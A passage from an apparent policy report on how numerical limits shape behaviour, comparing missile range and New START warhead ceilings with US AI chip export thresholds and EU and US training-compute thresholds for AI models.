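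President Moon Jae-in announced the end of the missile guidelines on 21 May 2021, after meeting President Biden. If South Korea had still wanted much more range, it should then have started on a longer-range missile, but Yang reported in *Abolition of Missile Guidelines... Will Missiles Be Developed to Counter China?* that the military did not seem to be doing so. Even a slight increase beyond 800 kilometres would have brought parts of China within reach, so diplomacy may have replaced the guidelines as the restraint. South Korea also already had cruise missiles, which the ballistic limit did not cover, with ranges of up to about 1,500 kilometres according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*.

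The payload grew instead. The Hyunmoo-4's 2-ton warhead weighs four times the old maximum. In October 2024 South Korea paraded the Hyunmoo-5, whose warhead reportedly weighs about 8 tons, enough to attack deeply buried bunkers. A missile that can lift 8 tons can carry a much lighter warhead much further, and published estimates of its range run from a few hundred kilometres to several thousand. Every version of the guidelines before 2017 would have prohibited the Hyunmoo-5. Its makers seem to have wanted a heavier warhead more than a longer range, so tracking range alone would have missed the change.

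### Stopping at 290 and 499 kilometres

The 300-kilometre figure came from the Missile Technology Control Regime. Since 1987 its members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Five hundred kilograms is the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres is the length of a small theatre of war. Members also control exports of missiles that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load, though less strictly. They can still build longer-range missiles for their own forces.

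Manufacturers therefore have a reason to sell missiles that fall just under the limit. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, while its own army's version can fly up to about 500 kilometres. BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, had an announced range of 290 kilometres. Russia belonged to the regime and India did not, so a longer-range missile would have caused difficulties for Russia.

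India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016. In March 2017 it tested a version of BrahMos that could fly more than 400 kilometres. Engineers rarely add 40 per cent to a missile's range in nine months, which suggests that the original design could already fly further and that its makers had held it to 290 kilometres to stay under the regime's 300-kilometre limit. The limit no longer mattered for India's own missiles, but it still applied to exports, and the Philippines bought the 290-kilometre version when it ordered BrahMos in 2022.

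The United States faced a different limit, at 500 kilometres. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. The US Army later required a range of 60 to 499 kilometres for its new Precision Strike Missile, the successor to a rocket-artillery missile that reached about 300 kilometres, according to the defence publisher Janes. The Army also wanted each launch pod to hold two missiles instead of one, which meant a smaller missile and made long range harder to achieve.

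The treaty plainly determined the 499-kilometre figure, since nobody would arrive at it by studying targets, but the Army already wanted a longer range before the treaty ended. In July 2019, a month before the American withdrawal, Roque reported in *US Army ready to extend PrSM range, delays flight testing* that Army leaders were looking for places to test the missile beyond 499 kilometres. They expected the manufacturers to gain the first extra distance by changing software and to need other changes later.

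In October 2021 a missile flew from California over the Pacific in a test of how far past the old requirement it could go. The Army lost its signal at 499.2 kilometres. General Mike Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, told Breaking Defense (2021) that he was confident it had gone "probably further". *Precision Strike Missile*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, still gives the range as "499+" kilometres.

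The Army fielded the Precision Strike Missile in 2023 and first used it in combat in 2026, against Iran, as DefenseScoop's *Precision Strike Missile, made possible by Trump’s treaty withdrawal, has combat debut* (2026) reports. Defence Industry Europe's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) expanded U.S. Army long-range fires* gives an expected range of about 700 kilometres for later versions, and possibly more than 1,000. Those plans are good evidence that the INF limit had kept the Army from the range it wanted. Part of that demand was new, however. The United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that violated it, and American commanders also wanted to counter the many Chinese missiles that the treaty had never covered.

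## START and New START ceilings, 1991–2026

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Its ceilings required the United States to scrap 646 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 900, compared with 33 and 254 under SALT II. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations. The treaty came into force on 5 December 1994 and gave its parties seven years to complete the reductions.

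The table compares the limits with the forces declared in September 1990 and those left at the deadline in December 2001. The 1990 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and the 2001 figures come from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). The last column is an American projection. Russia's figures, which the Acronym Institute published, were almost the same, at 1,136 delivery vehicles and 5,518 warheads.

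| | Limit | US, 1990 | Limit ÷ 1990 force | US, 2001 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Limit ÷ 1990 force | Former Soviet Union, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 0.71 | 1,238 | 2,500 | 0.64 | 1,140 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 0.57 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 0.58 | 5,520 |
| Of these, on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 0.60 | 4,812 | 9,416 | 0.52 | 4,900 |

Two other limits mainly constrained Moscow. The State Department's text of the *START Treaty* allows each side 154 heavy ICBMs with 1,540 warheads, exactly half the Soviet SS-18 force, and a combined missile throw weight of 3,600 tonnes. In 1994, Soviet missiles had a throw weight of 5,930 tonnes and American missiles 2,177 tonnes. The United States could therefore have increased its throw weight by nearly two thirds, but it cut it by a fifth.

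### Counting warheads by type

START's negotiators extended SALT II's rule of counting launchers by missile type. They assigned each type a number of warheads, usually the most it had carried in a flight test, and the parties multiplied that number by the number of launchers. The 500 American Minuteman IIIs, at three warheads each, counted as 1,500 in 1990. By July 2001 Ukraine had sent all its warheads to Russia but had not yet destroyed 13 silos for the ten-warhead SS-24. Those empty silos still counted as 130 warheads.

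Bombers counted for much less than they could carry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead but could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. The 95 American B-1s therefore added 95 warheads to the total in 1990, although they could have carried at least 1,520 weapons.

SALT had relied on satellites to verify compliance. START added inspectors on the ground, an exchange of detailed data every six months and shared measurements from missile tests. A country could remove a silo from the count only by excavating it to a depth of eight metres or blowing it up to a depth of six.

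Some of these cuts would have come without a treaty, since the Cold War was over and Russia was poor. But the ceiling seems to have determined where the American cuts stopped, and when. At the end of July 2001 the United States still had 7,013 warheads counted under the treaty. By 5 December it had 5,949, which was 51 under the limit, so almost a quarter of an eleven-year reduction fell in the last four months. Neither side came near the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles. Each averaged about 4.8 warheads per vehicle, and at that rate 1,250 vehicles were enough to reach the 6,000-warhead limit.

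The next ceiling, in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, adopted a range the United States had already planned. In November 2001 President George W. Bush had announced that the country would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. The treaty had no counting rules, so each government decided for itself what "deployed" meant. The United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia did not.

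### New START and the American cuts

In July 2009 Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed that a new treaty would cap each side's warheads at a number between 1,500 and 1,675 and its delivery vehicles at a number between 500 and 1,100. The ends of the delivery-vehicle range seem to match the forces the two countries already had. Russia had just over 500 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had about 1,100, including empty launchers.

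The American and Russian presidents signed New START on 8 April 2010. From 5 February 2018, each country could have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, including empty silos and submarines under repair. The State Department said the limits were based on analysis that Pentagon planners did for the 2010 review of nuclear policy, so American military planning shaped these numbers before the treaty set them.

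The 2011 figures in the next table come from the first data exchange, as reported in Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, and the 2021 figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

| | Limit | US, Feb 2011 | Limit ÷ 2011 force | US, Sept 2021 | Russia, Feb 2011 | Limit ÷ 2011 force | Russia, Sept 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
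| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 0.86 | 1,389 | 1,537 | 1.01 | 1,458 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 0.79 | 665 | 521 | 1.34 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 0.71 | 800 | 865 | 0.92 | 742 |

The American cut of 324 launchers and bombers was easier than it looks. It included 100 silos that the Air Force had emptied by 2008. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, also estimated that fewer than half of the 144 bombers in the American count had a nuclear mission. By his estimate, the empty silos and the bombers without a nuclear mission account for more than half of the reduction. Britain could similarly offer old battleships in 1922 that it was already discarding. The rest of the American reduction was real, as the navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine and the Air Force finished reducing its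 Minutemen to one warhead each.

The United States then stayed at the ceiling, declaring exactly 800 launchers and bombers in both September 2017 and September 2021. Its deployed warheads were somewhat below 1,550, mainly because one or two submarines were always out of service. Yet in June 2013 Obama had said that the Pentagon thought the country could manage with up to a third fewer warheads, or roughly 1,030, but that he would go that low only together with Russia. The wish to remain equal to Russia can explain why the force stayed where it was even though planners thought the country needed fewer warheads. It can also explain why Gerald Ford spoke in 1974 of keeping forces "up to that ceiling."

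### Russia's unfilled allowance

Under New START, Russia could have deployed 179 more missiles and bombers in 2011, but it never did. The Congressional Research Service lists totals between 485 and 528 for the next ten years. Critics of the treaty took the low starting figure as proof that Russia would have cut its forces anyway, and that only the United States had made a concession.

One reason is that Russia's old missiles were wearing out about as fast as its factories could replace them. Another follows from the way it loads them. Kristensen concluded from the first exchange that Russia normally puts as many warheads on a missile as it will carry, while the United States loads only some. Russia had about three warheads for each deployed missile or bomber, so 700 of them would have carried

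$$700 \times \frac{1{,}537}{521} \approx 2{,}065 \text{ warheads}$$

or about 500 too many. Russia could have filled the launcher allowance only by spreading its warheads more thinly over more missiles, which costs more and adds nothing to the number of warheads.

The warhead count moved much more than the launcher count.

| Russian data | Warheads | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads for each |
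|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,537 | 521 | 3.0 |
| Spring 2014 | 1,512 | 498 | 3.0 |
| September 2014 | 1,643 | 528 | 3.1 |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | 508 | 3.5 |
| September 2017 | 1,561 | 503 | 3.1 |
| February 2018 | 1,444 | 527 | 2.7 |
| September 2021 | 1,458 | 527 | 2.8 |

Russia first passed 1,550 within months of the treaty taking effect, with 1,566 warheads in September 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). The big rise came after 2014, as Russia deployed new submarines and the RS-24, a multiple-warhead land-based missile that replaced the single-warhead SS-25, faster than it retired its older multiple-warhead missiles. None of this broke the treaty, because the limit did not apply until February 2018, but some American analysts read the 2016 figures as a sign that Russia meant to leave the treaty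 without ever making cuts.

Russia cut its deployed warheads by 352 in the 17 months before the 2018 deadline, and stayed below 1,550 for as long as it published figures. It would eventually have retired its heavy SS-18 and SS-19 missiles because of their age. But its warhead count had risen by almost 300 in the two and a half years before the cut, and the reversal just before the deadline is hard to explain without the treaty. The warhead ceiling probably did keep Russia's count down after 2018, while the launcher ceiling was too high to matter. The published data do not list missile types, so we cannot tell how much of the cut came from scrapping missiles and how much from taking warheads off missiles that Russia kept.

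### One bomber, one warhead

New START dropped START's attributed numbers for missiles and counted the warheads actually on board. That made inspection essential. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and pick one missile to check. If a country had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles, one random check would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and ten checks would have a chance of

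$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65 \text{ per cent}$$

This method does not work for bombers. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them, so an inspector would find none. The negotiators settled on counting each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen calls these warheads "fake". Russia's 76 bombers counted as 76 warheads in 2011, but they could have carried 1,216 at 16 cruise missiles each, the most that START's negotiators had assumed for a Soviet bomber.

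Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official who had warned the Senate about Russia's room to grow, argued in a 2021 paper for the think tank CSBA that the bomber rule entitled both sides to build up, "as the Russians ultimately did". The rule did allow this, but the declared figures support his claim about Russia only for the years before 2018. By 2021 Russia declared fewer warheads than it had ten years earlier. Any lasting growth would have to be in bomber weapons, which the rule undercounts, or in weapons outside the treaty.

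New START did not limit missile defences, warheads in storage or any shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Obama and Medvedev had agreed in April 2009 to leave out. Kristensen estimated in 2011 that Russia had between 3,700 and 5,400 shorter-range warheads and the United States about 760. Vladimir Putin later announced several new kinds of long-range weapon, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, which the treaty's definitions did not cover. American officials complained about these weapons in 2019, although most of them would not be ready until the late 2020s.

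Competition therefore continued outside the ceilings, but New START was not clearly the cause. Russia's shorter-range arsenal long predated the treaty, and Putin presented the new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. A country that wanted only to get round a limit on launchers would also have used up its launcher allowance first, since ordinary missiles are cheaper than nuclear-powered ones.

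China never signed New START, so its buildup could not have been an evasion of the treaty. Its force was still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but by 2021 it was building a large number of new missile silos. Donald Trump's first administration wanted to replace New START with a treaty that bound all three countries. An equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have let China, which had several hundred, at least double its force, a headroom ratio of 2 or more.

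### The treaty runs out

In February 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended New START by five years, the longest extension it allowed. By then the two countries had halted inspections because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them. On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to admit inspectors, and three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Russia stopped sending data, and in January 2025 the State Department (2025) reported that it could not give totals for Russian forces.

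In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the central limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Washington did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in the Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked about a successor.

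Those talks do not seem to have got far. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined dialogue under present conditions and wanted a better agreement that included China. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

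On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". He said the Chinese had offered to stop if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. He found that hard to do, but also thought a country needed only about ten. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

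### Adding warheads to existing missiles

Without the treaty, the quickest way to enlarge either force is to put more warheads on missiles already in service. The United States has more room to do this. In September 2016 it had 416 deployed ICBMs and 209 deployed submarine missiles, carrying 1,311 warheads between them. With START's old numbers of three warheads for a Minuteman III and eight for a Trident II, the same missiles would carry

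$$416 \times 3 + 209 \times 8 = 2{,}920 \text{ warheads}$$

This is an upper estimate, since a fully loaded missile has a shorter range and old warhead mountings may no longer be usable. But the warheads were available, as Kristensen counted about 2,290 strategic ones in reserve in 2011. Russia had hardly any spare missile warheads then. But it has since deployed 1,796 warheads on 508 missiles and bombers, so it could probably exceed 1,550 again without new launchers if it still has the missiles it took warheads off.

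Neither government announced such a step between July and November 2026. On 25 July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking of raising its number of warheads but had confirmed it was ready to use its spare capacity quickly and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, as Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов* for Russian state television. Gatilov was blaming the United States for the end of the treaty, so he would have had good reason to mention added warheads if Russia had known of any.

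Russia might not have known, however. Satellites cannot count warheads, and nobody has inspected a missile since 2020. Ten months is also a short time to judge by. The Soviet Union did not expand its launcher force in the four years after Reagan abandoned the SALT limits, but expansion then meant building missiles. Loading stored warheads onto submarine missiles takes much less time, so if the ceiling of 1,550 was constraining the United States, the increase should appear first on its submarines.

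## Limits already applied to AI chips and models, 2022–2026

No treaty limits AI chips or models. The numerical limits in force are American export rules on chips, the European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws. They bind companies rather than governments, and the government that sets a limit can change it alone. These rules are therefore weak evidence of how countries would treat a ceiling they had negotiated, but they show how AI firms respond when crossing a numerical threshold would bring new burdens.

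### The 2022 chip rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, stopped most sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Exporters could still apply for a licence, but officials would start from a presumption of denial. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that reached two thresholds at once.

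One line was for processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The line was 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers:

$$600 \times 8 = 300 \times 16 = 4{,}800$$

Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits gives roughly the same score either way.

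The other threshold was a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

The bureau appears to have based both thresholds on the A100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had sold since 2020. The A100 has a processing performance of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. The figures for Nvidia's newer H100 are about 15,800 and 900.

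Chips needed a licence only if they exceeded both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia had to lower just one of the two. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left processing performance unchanged, and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800. In November 2022 the company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit.

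The best-known buyer was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s over about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage traffic over the slower links. They also reduced the computing needed by choosing a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters on any one piece of text. V3 competed with the leading American models of a few months earlier, so the limit on link speed had made training more awkward without preventing it. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money, which suggests that the controls as a whole did hold it back.

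### The 2023 rule and the H20

When V3 came out, the H800 had not been legally available in China for more than a year. In October 2023 officials explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips not covered by the first rule could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. They dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review noted, so slowing a chip's links no longer kept it outside the controls.

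They replaced it with performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more small chips. The new thresholds for data-centre chips sold to China were as follows.

| Processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
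| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to the bureau |

Advance notice gave the government 25 days to object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, were exempt if their processing performance was below 4,800.

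Within about a month, news reports described three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China. The most powerful, the H20, used the same piece of silicon as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, but Nvidia had disabled most of its computing capacity. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

$$148 \times 16 = 2{,}368 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2{,}368}{814} \approx 2.9$$

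The H20's processing performance was 2,368, far below the 4,800 threshold and 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. It was still above 1,600, so the density tests applied, but the chip's density of 2.9 was below both density thresholds, 5.92 and 3.2. Nvidia could therefore ship the H20 without a licence or advance notice. Another 2 trillion operations a second would have raised its processing performance to 2,400 and made it subject to the notice requirement.

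The next table sets Nvidia's chips for China beside the originals. The figures come from published specifications, and the densities follow from them.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Line it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | link speed of 600 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | none |
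| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | link speed of 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | no fast link | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | no fast link | 5.2 | performance of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | no fast link | 8.7 | none |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,707 | no fast link | 7.7 | performance of 4,800 |

The H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D each came within 4 per cent of a different limit. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D, a gaming card, in China in December 2023 because the ordinary RTX 4090 was over the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres. Nvidia turned off about a ninth of the card's processing cores, which brought it 2 per cent under the limit.

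The revised rule no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes a second in the H20. The rule did not limit memory either, and the H20 could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the original H100. Memory speed often decides how fast a chip runs a finished model, so the H20 was much better at serving users than its processing score suggests.

These chips are clearer evidence that a limit set a design than any of the naval or missile cases. They appeared within weeks of each rule and fell just under whichever limit applied, and they can be compared with the unrestricted versions that Nvidia kept selling in other countries. But Nvidia was cutting existing products down to a limit, as the nuclear weapons laboratories had done with their tests, while the navies had built up to theirs. The rules did not make Nvidia want to sell a more powerful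 chip in China than it would have otherwise.

### New rules for each new chip

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not control the H20 until sixteen months later, in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip with the same memory speed or link speed would need a licence. The 2023 rule had not limited either feature. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

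Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the new limit of 1,400. Meanwhile, the U.S. government had let Nvidia resume H20 sales three months after halting them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

In January 2026 it went much further, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule's two examples are Nvidia's H200, with a processing performance of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900. The H200 has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20.

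The MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the new line, so officials probably chose the line to fit it. They also made it hard to design another chip to the same figure, because only chips already on sale in the United States on the day of publication qualify. A chip that Nvidia designed afterwards with a score of 20,990 would still face a presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change to the specifications since the chip first went on sale.

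The rule also limits the total processing performance of each product that a company ships to China to half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and the allowance would grow with every further American sale. Licensing officers determine how strict this is in practice. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

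Chinese companies had another way to use restricted chips, which was to rent them in data centres abroad. In guidance dated 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were. That did not settle what happened when a foreign-owned data centre rented its chips to a Chinese customer. The bureau addressed this in November with a rule that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping chips. (In the bureau's documents "super intelligence" now simply means AI.)

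An American interim final rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, according to a law firm's note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considered the risk of chips being passed on from these five countries higher than normal, and that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

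EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for some of this remote access as a combined processing performance of 12 million. Since an H200 scores about 15,800, that corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

DeepSeek trained V3 on almost three times the rule's limit of 12 million in processing performance. If data centres respond as Nvidia did, some will offer Chinese customers slightly under 12 million each, but the rule is too new to know whether they will.

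### Thresholds for models

The limits on models are thresholds rather than caps, so a developer that crosses one may still sell the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Alexander Erben and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, sets them out and adds that the Act expects the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes.

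In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

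Heim and Koessler noted that the European threshold was below the largest models of the time and the American one above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. If the thresholds are treated as ceilings, dividing each by that figure gives a headroom ratio of 0.2 for the European threshold and 2 for the American one.

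Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, listed about 20 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the end of December 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. It knew of no models above 10<sup>26</sup> in December and listed two in April. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. For models above 10<sup>26</sup>, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. A smooth curve from 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> in April 2025 to the median of 165 gives roughly 60 at the end of 2026, but this is only an interpolation, and companies have published less about their training since the forecast.

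The European duties may cover fewer models than these totals, because some developers release models only in China and the Act may not cover image and video generators. They could also cover more, because a company that substantially modifies another developer's model may take on duties of its own.

### No sign of models held just below the line

There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model's training compute just below 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to avoid these rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several techniques that could let a developer do so. It also quotes the Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter, who thinks the European threshold encourages companies to fit their models under it.

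The little evidence there is suggests the opposite. Training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes months, so the developers of the two models that Epoch AI listed in April 2025 must have planned them, and probably did most of the training, while Biden's order was still in force. The reporting requirement did not stop them. They may have expected Trump to revoke the order, as he had promised, but they would have had to start planning before they knew who would win the election.

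DeepSeek-V3 was trained with roughly a third of the compute that would reach the European threshold. A shortage of chips explains its size better than an effort to stay under the threshold, and DeepSeek published the details of its training, which a company worried about the threshold would have had less reason to do. Meta has kept some of its models out of Europe, but it cited uncertainty about European regulation, especially over personal data, rather than the compute threshold.

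Avoidance could also go unnoticed. It might appear as a cluster of models with training compute just under 10<sup>25</sup>, like the cluster of Soviet nuclear tests that Sykes found near 138 kilotons. But most developers keep their figures secret, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would blur any cluster. Kumar and Manning provide a rough baseline because they fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, before either threshold could have affected anyone. If far fewer models than they expect exceed the line in 2027 and 2028, while the number just below it grows, avoidance would be one explanation. They acknowledge that the rules might make companies less willing to release large models, but their forecast does not account for this.

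### Paperwork and lost sales

Costs may explain the difference between chips and models, though this is an untested inference. A chip over the export line earns nothing in China, while one just under it can earn billions of dollars because Chinese customers have few alternatives and will pay for a weaker product. Nvidia also has to weaken only the chips it sends to China and can sell the originals elsewhere.

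A developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If it were planning a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, it would have to cut its compute by two thirds to stay below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and offer a weaker model in every country, while its rivals did not. In return it would save the cost of evaluations, reports and security measures, many of which the largest developers already carry out for their own reasons. Even that saving would be uncertain, because the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as high-impact on other grounds.

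A smaller company planning to use 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has more reason to stay below the line. It could do so by giving up about a tenth of the compute, which users might hardly notice, and the paperwork would take up a larger share of its budget. Harned's law firm briefing, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, repeats a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that training at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million. Many companies can afford that, and as more of them approach the line, avoidance should become more likely than it was when only a handful of very large companies had models near it.

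A threshold that moves with the largest models would be harder to plan around, because a developer could not know in advance exactly where it would be when its model was ready. Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast about 14 to 16 new ones a year, with little change to 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. But under a moving threshold, a model could drop out of the rules because somebody else had trained a bigger one, without becoming any less dangerous.

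### What counts as training compute

The export rules measure a chip, which a laboratory can test. Training compute is a total of past activity, and there are two usual ways of estimating it. One starts from the model and the amount of text it processed, at about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, so

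$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The other starts from the hardware. An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 2.788 million chip-hours come to

$$2.788 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 990 \times 10^{12} \approx 9.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

at full speed. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and the two figures agree if DeepSeek's chips ran at a third of their top speed. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and hours would have to guess that fraction. DeepSeek also did much of the work on 8-bit numbers, of which an H800 can process twice as many a second, and a plain count of operations gives an 8-bit one the same weight as a 16-bit one. The export rules avoid that difficulty by multiplying by the number of bits.

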